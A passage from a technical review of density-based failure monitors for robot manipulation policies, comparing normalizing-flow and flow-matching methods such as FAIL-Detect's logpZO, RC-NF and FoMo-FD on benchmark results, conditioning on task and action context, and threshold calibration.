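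Corrections need to work where the likelihood already succeeds as well as where it fails. Ratios and compression made detection worse in the first case, which may be common for policy features, since FAIL-Detect's scores tended to rise with unfamiliar towels. Combining several statistics looks the most promising of these corrections for a robot, because it did well in both cases and reuses terms that lopO already computes.

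### Scaling and reducing the features

Engineers can also change the embeddings before fitting the flow. Scaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1 adds the same constant to every log-likelihood, so it does not change the ranking under an exact density. It can still make training easier, and it affects scores from a solver with few steps. In the earlier example, an extreme point along a thin direction scored only 0.80 with ten Euler steps instead of 100. Whitening, which rotates the data onto its principal directions and scales each one to a standard deviation of 1, raises the ten-step score to 77. But it also gives full weight to harmless changes in thin directions, such as slight shifts in lighting.

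Reducing the number of dimensions can make small differences easier to detect. In the earlier example, a shift of three standard deviations in one of 274 coordinates gave an AUROC of about 61%. Keeping only 30 coordinates, including the shifted one, raises the AUROC to about 76%, but discarding the shifted coordinate lowers it to 50%. Principal component analysis keeps the directions that vary most in successful runs, which may not be the ones that change in a failure. FAIL-Detect's PCA-kmeans baseline reduces policy features this way and performs poorly on the Square task.

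### Bridges between clusters

Even with suitable features, a flow with a single Gaussian base cannot completely separate two clusters. The Gaussian covers one connected region, and a continuous, invertible map can stretch and bend that region but cannot split it. Suppose the embeddings form one cluster while the robot reaches for an object and another while it carries the object. Some strip of noise space has to map to the gap between them, so the flow falsely assigns density to a region connecting the two clusters.

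In the earlier example of a robot that passes a block about 10 cm to either side, heading straight at the block has an exact negative log-likelihood of 50.9. To reproduce this score, the flow must stretch a tiny interval of noise across the whole gap. If the trained network can stretch noise by a factor of at most 100, the density in the middle is at least 0.004 per centimetre, which gives a score of at most 5.5. A robot that passes 2.8 cm from the centre of either normal group also scores about 5.5.

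A larger network can stretch the noise more, but extreme stretching makes training and likelihood calculations unstable. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, change the base distribution instead. Their method draws a vector z from a standard Gaussian π and accepts it with a learned probability a(z|y), where y is a class label. If it rejects T − 1 vectors in a row, it accepts the next one regardless. The resulting density is

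p(z|y) = (1 − α) · a(z|y) · π(z) / Z + α · π(z), with α = (1 − Z)^(T−1),

where Z is the average acceptance probability for that class. In one dimension, for example, the network could learn to reject everything between −0.5 and 0.5. Z is then 0.62, and with T = 10 the density in that strip falls to about 0.02% of the Gaussian's. The base now has two separate peaks, so the flow no longer has to create the gap by itself.

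Feng and colleagues apply the method to object detectors. They fit a Glow flow to the detector's logits, which are its class scores before conversion to probabilities. They train the flow with an information-bottleneck objective, which balances modelling the density against separating the classes. The next table gives results in percent on two benchmarks with objects from unknown classes.

| Base and training | Pascal VOC, AUROC | Pascal VOC, detected at 5% false alarms | COCO, AUROC | COCO, detected at 5% false alarms |
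|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 91.5 | 72.2 | 92.4 | 68.2 |
| Gaussian mixture with bottleneck | 93.4 | 73.1 | 92.4 | 71.1 |
| Learned base, ordinary training | 91.9 | 72.5 | 92.4 | 68.3 |
| Learned base with bottleneck | 94.6 | 78.5 | 93.4 | 73.3 |

The full method did best on every measure, but the learned class-dependent base added almost nothing without the bottleneck objective. The gain therefore does not come only from removing bridges, and it requires class labels. A policy does not have these labels, but task phases or clusters of embeddings could replace them.

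Feng and colleagues also tested the method for an aerial inspection robot. They trained a detector on synthetic images of a valve and a crawler robot, then used the flow to flag false detections among real objects. The method outperformed the others, especially at low false alarm rates, and added little computation on the robot's embedded processor. But the experiment did not involve a learned policy or task failures, and the method scores each image separately.

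A base with several peaks would also help logpZO. In the block example, a base with peaks at −10 and 10 lets the flow leave every position unchanged. If the monitor replaces the squared length of z with the negative logarithm of the base density, a robot heading straight at the block scores 50.9 instead of 0, without a divergence calculation. Flow matching can use such a base by drawing its noise from it, preferably pairing each cluster of embeddings with its own peak so that the training paths do not cross the gap. RC-NF, a monitor built for robots, uses a simpler method that moves the mean of its base Gaussian according to the task.

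## Conditioning the density on task, history and action

An embedding can be common in successful runs and still be wrong for the moment when it occurs. A conditional density, written p(x | c), measures how common an embedding x is in a given context c, such as the current task, the preceding frames or the robot's commands. Two monitors from 2026, RC-NF and FoMo-FD, use conditional flows. In their developers' tests, both detected many failures that FAIL-Detect's flow missed. However, a conditional score can look normal when the context itself is abnormal.

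### A familiar frame at the wrong moment

Suppose a robot has to put a ball in a drawer, and the ball falls back onto the table on the way. The scene now looks much as it did before the grasp, and every successful run contains frames of a ball lying on the table.

Let x be the measured height of the ball. In half of the frames from successful runs, the ball lies on the tabletop and x has a mean of 0 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. In the other half, the robot is carrying the ball and x has a mean of 15 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm. The table gives the negative log-likelihood with and without context.

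| Invented case | Without context | Given that the robot should be carrying the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Ball carried at 15 cm | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Ball dropped, at 0 cm | 0.9 | 29.7 |

Without context, even an exact density scores the dropped ball as more normal than the carried one. *Out of Context* (2026) likewise notes that, in anomaly detection generally, an observation that is rare overall can be normal in its context, and a common one can be abnormal. Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026), in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, apply this point to sensor data, where an ordinary likelihood does not measure whether a series follows its usual dynamics.

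FAIL-Detect's embedding already contains some context, because it includes the joint readings. A joint density should therefore be lower when the ball is on the table and the arm is at the drawer, since that combination is unusual. As with the earlier split into image and state, log p(x, c) is the sum of log p(x | c) and log p(c). The mismatch lowers log p(x | c), but ordinary variation in log p(c) can hide it. Suppose 200 of the 274 numbers in the Square embedding describe the context, and all 274 are independent and Gaussian. A mismatch that lowers log p(x | c) by 20 nats is then 1.7 standard deviations of the joint log-density but 3.3 standard deviations of the conditional one. Dropping log p(c) makes the mismatch easier to detect, but the score then no longer reflects whether the context itself is unusual.

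Context can enter a flow through its base distribution or its coupling layers. *Learning Likelihoods with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2019) uses both. It makes the mean and variance of the base Gaussian depend on the context, and feeds the context to the networks that compute the scales and shifts in the coupling layers. *Temporal-Conditioned Normalizing Flows for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses previous observations as the context for the coupling layers.

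### RC-NF

*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for robot manipulation that uses a flow to model the motion of objects, given the robot's state and the task. The flow does not model policy embeddings, so the results are only indirect evidence of how densities over such embeddings behave.

RC-NF has three inputs:

- **Object points.** SAM2, a segmentation network, outlines the relevant objects in each camera frame, and the monitor samples a grid of points inside each outline. The flow models the two-dimensional image positions of these points over a window of 12 steps.
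- **Robot state.** This consists of the joint positions, the gripper state and the position and orientation of the hand over the same window.
- **Task embedding.** Each of the ten tasks gets a fixed vector with 12 numbers and a length of 5. An optimiser spreads the ten vectors as evenly as possible over a sphere.

The coupling layers split the object points by time. In the first layer, the network reads the earlier six steps and outputs the scale and shift for the later six. It therefore has to predict how the objects will move, which is more useful for detecting failures than predicting the colour of a neighbouring pixel.

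To make that prediction, the network processes the points in two branches. One centres and rescales the points in each frame, which leaves the shape of the set, including how the objects are arranged relative to each other. The other keeps the absolute positions that the first removes. The robot state, adjusted by the task embedding, is then the query that selects the relevant parts of the points' motion. RC-NF stacks 12 flow steps with such layers.

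The task embedding also sets the mean of the base Gaussian, so each task has its own target region in noise space. The score is the full negative log-likelihood, including the volume term:

score = ½‖z − μ_task‖² − (sum of the layers' volume terms) + constant.

Separating the means addresses a known weakness of conditional models, which can assign an input nearly the same likelihood when its label is wrong. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) calculates how much more likely an image must be under its correct label than under the others for the model to classify it with 99.999% confidence. With ten classes, the log-likelihoods must differ by about 14 nats (the paper gives 6, in base-10 logarithms). Image log-likelihoods run to thousands of nats and vary by far more than 14, so a wrong label goes undetected.

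In RC-NF, ten evenly spread task vectors are about 7.5 apart. The monitor repeats the task vector for every object point and both image coordinates, so with ten points the squared distance between two task means is about 1,100. A trajectory that lands on the wrong task's mean loses about 550 nats of log-density. However, the coupling layers also receive the task embedding, and a flexible enough flow could cancel this penalty by learning to shift its output by exactly the distance between the means. Separating the means therefore encourages sensitivity to the task but doesn't guarantee it.

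RC-NF uses one fixed threshold per task, calibrated on successful demonstrations much as FAIL-Detect calibrates its time-varying band. A fixed threshold requires scores to stay at a similar level throughout the task, so partway through training Zhou and colleagues start to sample the repetitive early motions less often and the more varied moments around the grasp more often. The flow then learns the density of this rebalanced data, which differs somewhat from the density of the real demonstrations.

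On a consumer graphics card, the monitor takes about 87 milliseconds per frame, of which SAM2 takes 50 and the flow 30. SAM2 also needs a box around each object in the first frame. On the real robot, Zhou and colleagues get these boxes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model. Seligmann and colleagues list this dependence on external, object-centred perception as RC-NF's main drawback. If the segmentation loses the ball, the flow receives the wrong points, and a better density would not fix this.

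### LIBERO-Anomaly-10

To test RC-NF, Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-Anomaly-10, a set of altered runs of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. It has three types of anomaly. In the first, the gripper stays open when it should close on an object. In the second, the simulator sets the gripper's friction to zero, so a held object slips out. The third applies only to the task of putting a book in the back compartment of a desk caddy. The robot moves towards the left, front or right compartment instead.

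RC-NF was trained on 50 successful demonstrations per task. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve. The average weights the first two types more heavily because each covers ten tasks, while the third has only three cases.

| Monitor | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.718 |
| GPT-5, shown the video | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 0.850 |
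| RC-NF | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.931 |
| RC-NF without task embedding | 0.877 | 0.867 | 0.814 | 0.864 |
| RC-NF without robot state | 0.633 | 0.744 | 0.893 | 0.715 |
| RC-NF without the shape branch | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.102 | 0.684 |

The robot state matters most when the gripper stays open. The object has not moved, so its points look normal, and only their relation to the departing arm is wrong. Without the robot state, RC-NF does about as well on average as FAIL-Detect.

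In the last row, the flow without the shape branch rated frames of the robot heading for the wrong compartment as more likely than normal frames in about 90% of pairs. This reversal resembles the house-number result, although the inputs here are object positions instead of pixels. Zhou and colleagues do not investigate the cause. Timing may contribute, because every abnormal frame comes later in its run than the normal ones, and late frames may score as more likely for reasons unrelated to the failure. Restoring the branch raised the area from 0.10 to 0.97 with the same type of density model, so the improvement came from the representation.

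The other results are also hard to interpret, because a score that only rose with elapsed time would do well on this benchmark, and the comparison does not include one as a baseline. RC-NF's published curves for the book task are evidence that its score does not just track time, because the score stays near 2 until the anomaly and then jumps.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much knowing the task helps. They added successful demonstrations of placing the book in the left, front and right compartments to the training data, so a book moving to the left was familiar and was wrong only if the instruction was to use the back compartment. RC-NF's performance hardly changed with the task embedding but fell to about 0.6 without it. FAIL-Detect's performance fell to 0.5, which is chance.

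FAIL-Detect could not have done better in that test because its input does not include the instruction. Xu and colleagues designed it with a separate model for each task, which would avoid this confusion. RC-NF also had an advantage in simulation, where the simulator's geometry supplied the first boxes around the objects. The average gap of 0.21 therefore combines the effects of conditioning, object tracking and task labels.

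On the real robot, an experimenter moved the ball from the gripper back to the table. On its own, the policy π0 carried on towards the drawer with an empty gripper. With RC-NF attached, the score rose, the arm moved back towards its starting position until the score fell below the threshold, and the policy then resumed the task. Zhou and colleagues show this only in individual runs and report no success rates. There has been no outside comparison either. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, wanted to compare their own monitor with a fast vision-based one but found that RC-NF's official code was not public.

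### FoMo-FD

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, condition on recent frames and commanded actions instead of a task label. Their monitor, FoMo-FD, needs no segmentation. It scores whether the scene has changed in the way that the robot's commands normally change it:

1. DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder that stays fixed, turns each frame into a grid of features. A variational autoencoder compresses the grid to 16 × 16 × 8, or 2,048 numbers. This compressed frame is x.
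2. The context c consists of four earlier compressed frames and the four actions that the policy commanded between the last of them and the current frame.
3. A flow-matching network learns the distribution of x given c from successful demonstrations.
4. During a run, the monitor waits until the robot has carried out the four actions, then follows the flow from the observed x at s = 0 to a noise vector z at s = 1. The score is ‖z‖².

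This score is logpZO conditioned on a context, and like logpZO it leaves out the volume term. Huang and colleagues compute a separate score for each of two cameras, one fixed above the workspace and one on the robot's wrist.

They solve the flow in one step of the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which combines four network evaluations. This avoids the zero score of the one-step formula in FAIL-Detect's appendix. If the network is ideal and the data are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, the step multiplies deviations from the mean by 1.98, close to the exact factor of 2. With a standard deviation of 0.01, however, it multiplies them by 2.8 instead of 100. Conditional distributions tend to be narrow because recent frames predict most of the next one, so the solver probably understates small deviations in many directions.

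The experiments use the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Two tasks are simulated (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two are real (retracting artificial tissue and inserting a shunt, a small tube). The test set has 320 failed rollouts, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful ones. A failure counts as detected only if the score exceeds the threshold at some point after the failure begins.

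| Score | Wrist camera: failures detected | Wrist camera: false alarms | Fixed camera: failures detected | Fixed camera: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 95.6% | 2.5% | 46.2% | 0% |
| FoMo-FD without actions | 83.4% | 3.8% | 46.9% | 2.5% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% | 47.2% | 2.5% |
| RND | 42.2% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 1.2% |
| Prediction error of the same network | 19.7% | 7.5% | 23.4% | 1.2% |

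FoMo-FD leads by a wide margin with the wrist camera but matches logpZO with the fixed camera, perhaps because the tool and the object take up less of the fixed camera's image.

The wrist result doesn't show how much of FoMo-FD's lead comes from conditioning, because the methods also used different features. logpZO used the policy's own visual features and joint readings, while FoMo-FD used compressed DINOv2 features that keep their spatial layout. An unconditional flow on the same compressed features would separate the effect of conditioning from that of the features, but the baselines don't include one. The version without actions isolates only the contribution of the actions, which is 12 percentage points.

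Part of logpZO's deficit also comes from its threshold. When Huang and colleagues chose thresholds afterwards to allow up to 5% false alarms in each task, logpZO detected 73.1% of failures and FoMo-FD detected 96.9%, both using the wrist camera.

The choice of score also affects how many failures are detected. Prediction error compares the observed frame with a single forecast from the same network, and it caught only a fifth of the failures. Huang and colleagues suggest that it penalises harmless variation, since several outcomes may be normal. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a third kind of score, the model's uncertainty about its own forecast. In the surgical tests, an adaptation of that score caught 4.1% of failures from the wrist camera. Uncertainty can be low even when the forecast is wrong.

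### Which failures need context

The next table counts detections for selected failures.

| Failure (number of rollouts) | FoMo-FD, wrist | Without actions, wrist | logpZO, wrist | FoMo-FD, fixed | logpZO, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood on the lens (40) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Odd starting position (20) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 19 |
| Sideways drift, ring (20) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sideways drift, shunt (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
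| Needle or ring slips (40) | 40 | 32 | 6 | 27 | 5 |
| Robot does not move as commanded (20) | 20 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Camera freezes (10) | 9 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Shunt misaligned (10) | 8 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

An unconditional density detects frames that look strange by themselves. Simulated blood droplets and blur triggered logpZO every time, from both cameras. Blur removes fine detail, which can make an image more likely under a density model trained on pixels, but the policy's features evidently kept enough of the change for logpZO to detect it. But the droplets add detail, so this only partly tests whether simpler scenes go undetected.

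logpZO missed every case in which the arm drifted sideways with the ring. Each frame probably resembled some point in a normal run, and only the sequence was wrong. The conditional score caught all 20 cases from the wrist camera even without the actions, so the history was enough. In the shunt task, logpZO caught the same kind of drift in all ten cases, perhaps because it carried the shunt to places where successful runs never go.

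The frozen camera, which FAIL-Detect did not test, may be a case of the likelihood paradox. Here logpZO caught one of ten wrist-camera freezes and no fixed-camera freezes. These counts do not establish that frozen frames score as more likely than normal ones, because a repeated frame may score like any other ordinary frame.

Conditioning on history alone does not solve this problem, because an unchanged frame is easy to predict from the frames before it. Conditioning on actions as well makes a still image improbable when the policy has commanded the arm to move, because the view should change. This raised the wrist-camera count from two to nine. Huang and colleagues point out that a dedicated check may be enough for a simple sensor fault like this one.

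The researchers induced 230 of these 320 failures by forcing the gripper open, moving objects or altering the robot's commands. The other 90 arose from the policy's own mistakes. Using the wrist camera, FoMo-FD detected 98.7% of the induced failures and 87.8% of the natural ones.

FoMo-FD compares less favourably with logpZO on natural failures, which the policy produced by itself, than it does in the totals. Adding up the published counts for these failures shows that FoMo-FD caught 79 of the 90 from the wrist camera and logpZO caught 52. From the fixed camera, logpZO caught 42 and FoMo-FD caught 18. The two methods tie on the fixed camera in the main results because FoMo-FD's advantage on induced failures offsets logpZO's large advantage on natural ones. On this evidence, an engineer limited to a fixed camera would have little reason to prefer FoMo-FD.

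Each threshold is the highest score in only 19 successful rollouts, the fewest that allow a 5% limit on false alarms. A given threshold therefore has a 14% chance of flagging more than a tenth of later successes. Across the four tasks, the chance that at least one wrist-camera threshold does so is about 44%. The measured false alarm rate of 2.5% is two rollouts out of 80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 8.7%. When Huang and colleagues trained the model with four different random seeds, the wrist-camera detection rate averaged 93.4% and the false alarm rate 4.7%.

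They calibrated on the policy's own successful rollouts. This mattered because the median peak score of these rollouts was 2 to 8% lower than that of expert demonstrations held out from training, and the scores varied less. RC-NF instead sets its threshold on expert demonstrations, so it may be badly calibrated for the policy it monitors. Neither approach protects against later changes such as hardware wear or sensor drift.

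### When the context is abnormal

A conditional score measures whether the latest frame fits its context, so it can miss a failure that was there from the start. Suppose a needle lies in the same place, far outside its usual area, in every frame of the history and in the next frame. The transition is normal, so log p(x | c) can stay high. The needle's unusual position lowers log p(c), but the score omits that term.

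This probably explains why FoMo-FD detected only three of 20 unusual starting positions from the fixed camera, compared with 19 for logpZO. From the wrist camera it detected all 20, but its average delay of 3.4 seconds was the longest for any kind of failure, compared with 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens.

The score can also be unreliable when the context is rare or new. *Unsupervised Contextual Anomaly Detection using Joint Deep Variational Generative Models* (2019) notes that training data contain little information about what is normal in a rare context, and even less in a new one. The flow then has to extrapolate, and its score may be too low or too high.

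The remedy is to monitor the context as well. Huang and colleagues combine FoMo-FD with logpZO and raise an alarm when either score passes its threshold.

| Camera | FoMo-FD alone: detected / false alarms | logpZO alone: detected / false alarms | Either score: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 46.2% / 0% | 47.2% / 2.5% | 64.1% / 0% |
| Wrist | 95.6% / 2.5% | 61.9% / 2.5% | 97.2% / 3.8% |

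With the fixed camera, the combination catches 57 more failures than FoMo-FD alone, so the two scores detect substantially different failures. With the wrist camera, it catches five more failures but also raises one more false alarm.

With the fixed camera, the combined test raised no false alarms, even though logpZO alone had flagged two of the 80 successes. The combined test counts only time steps at which both scores exist, and FoMo-FD needs several frames before it can produce one. The two false alarms presumably came during those frames, so a deployed monitor that used logpZO from the first frame would still have raised them.

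Combining scores also weakens the guarantee. If two scores each have a 5% limit, the combination is only guaranteed to stay within 10%. As with a two-sided alarm, keeping the total at 5% takes 39 calibration rollouts per task, about twice as many as Huang and colleagues collected.

Liu and colleagues also combine two alarms in ReAP, but their first score comes from a detector trained on both successes and failures. The second applies the same detector to the scene features predicted to follow the proposed actions. ReAP can therefore raise an alarm before the robot moves, whereas FoMo-FD has to observe the result first. *Foresight* (2026) also detects failures from predicted features and requires labelled failures. It names the computing time of large world models as a key limitation, particularly for fast tasks.

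On LIBERO-10, ReAP's combination scored higher than either of its parts on a balanced accuracy that rewards early detection. It scored 0.701 with the policy OpenVLA, compared with 0.671 and 0.683 for the parts, and 0.780 with π0, compared with 0.750 and 0.755.

Liu and colleagues, who did not develop logpZO, also tested it. With π0, its ordinary balanced accuracy was 0.862, practically equal to ReAP's 0.865, although logpZO learned only from successes. When the policy and its features changed to OpenVLA's, the balanced accuracy of this unconditional score fell to 0.531, close to chance, while ReAP reached 0.770.
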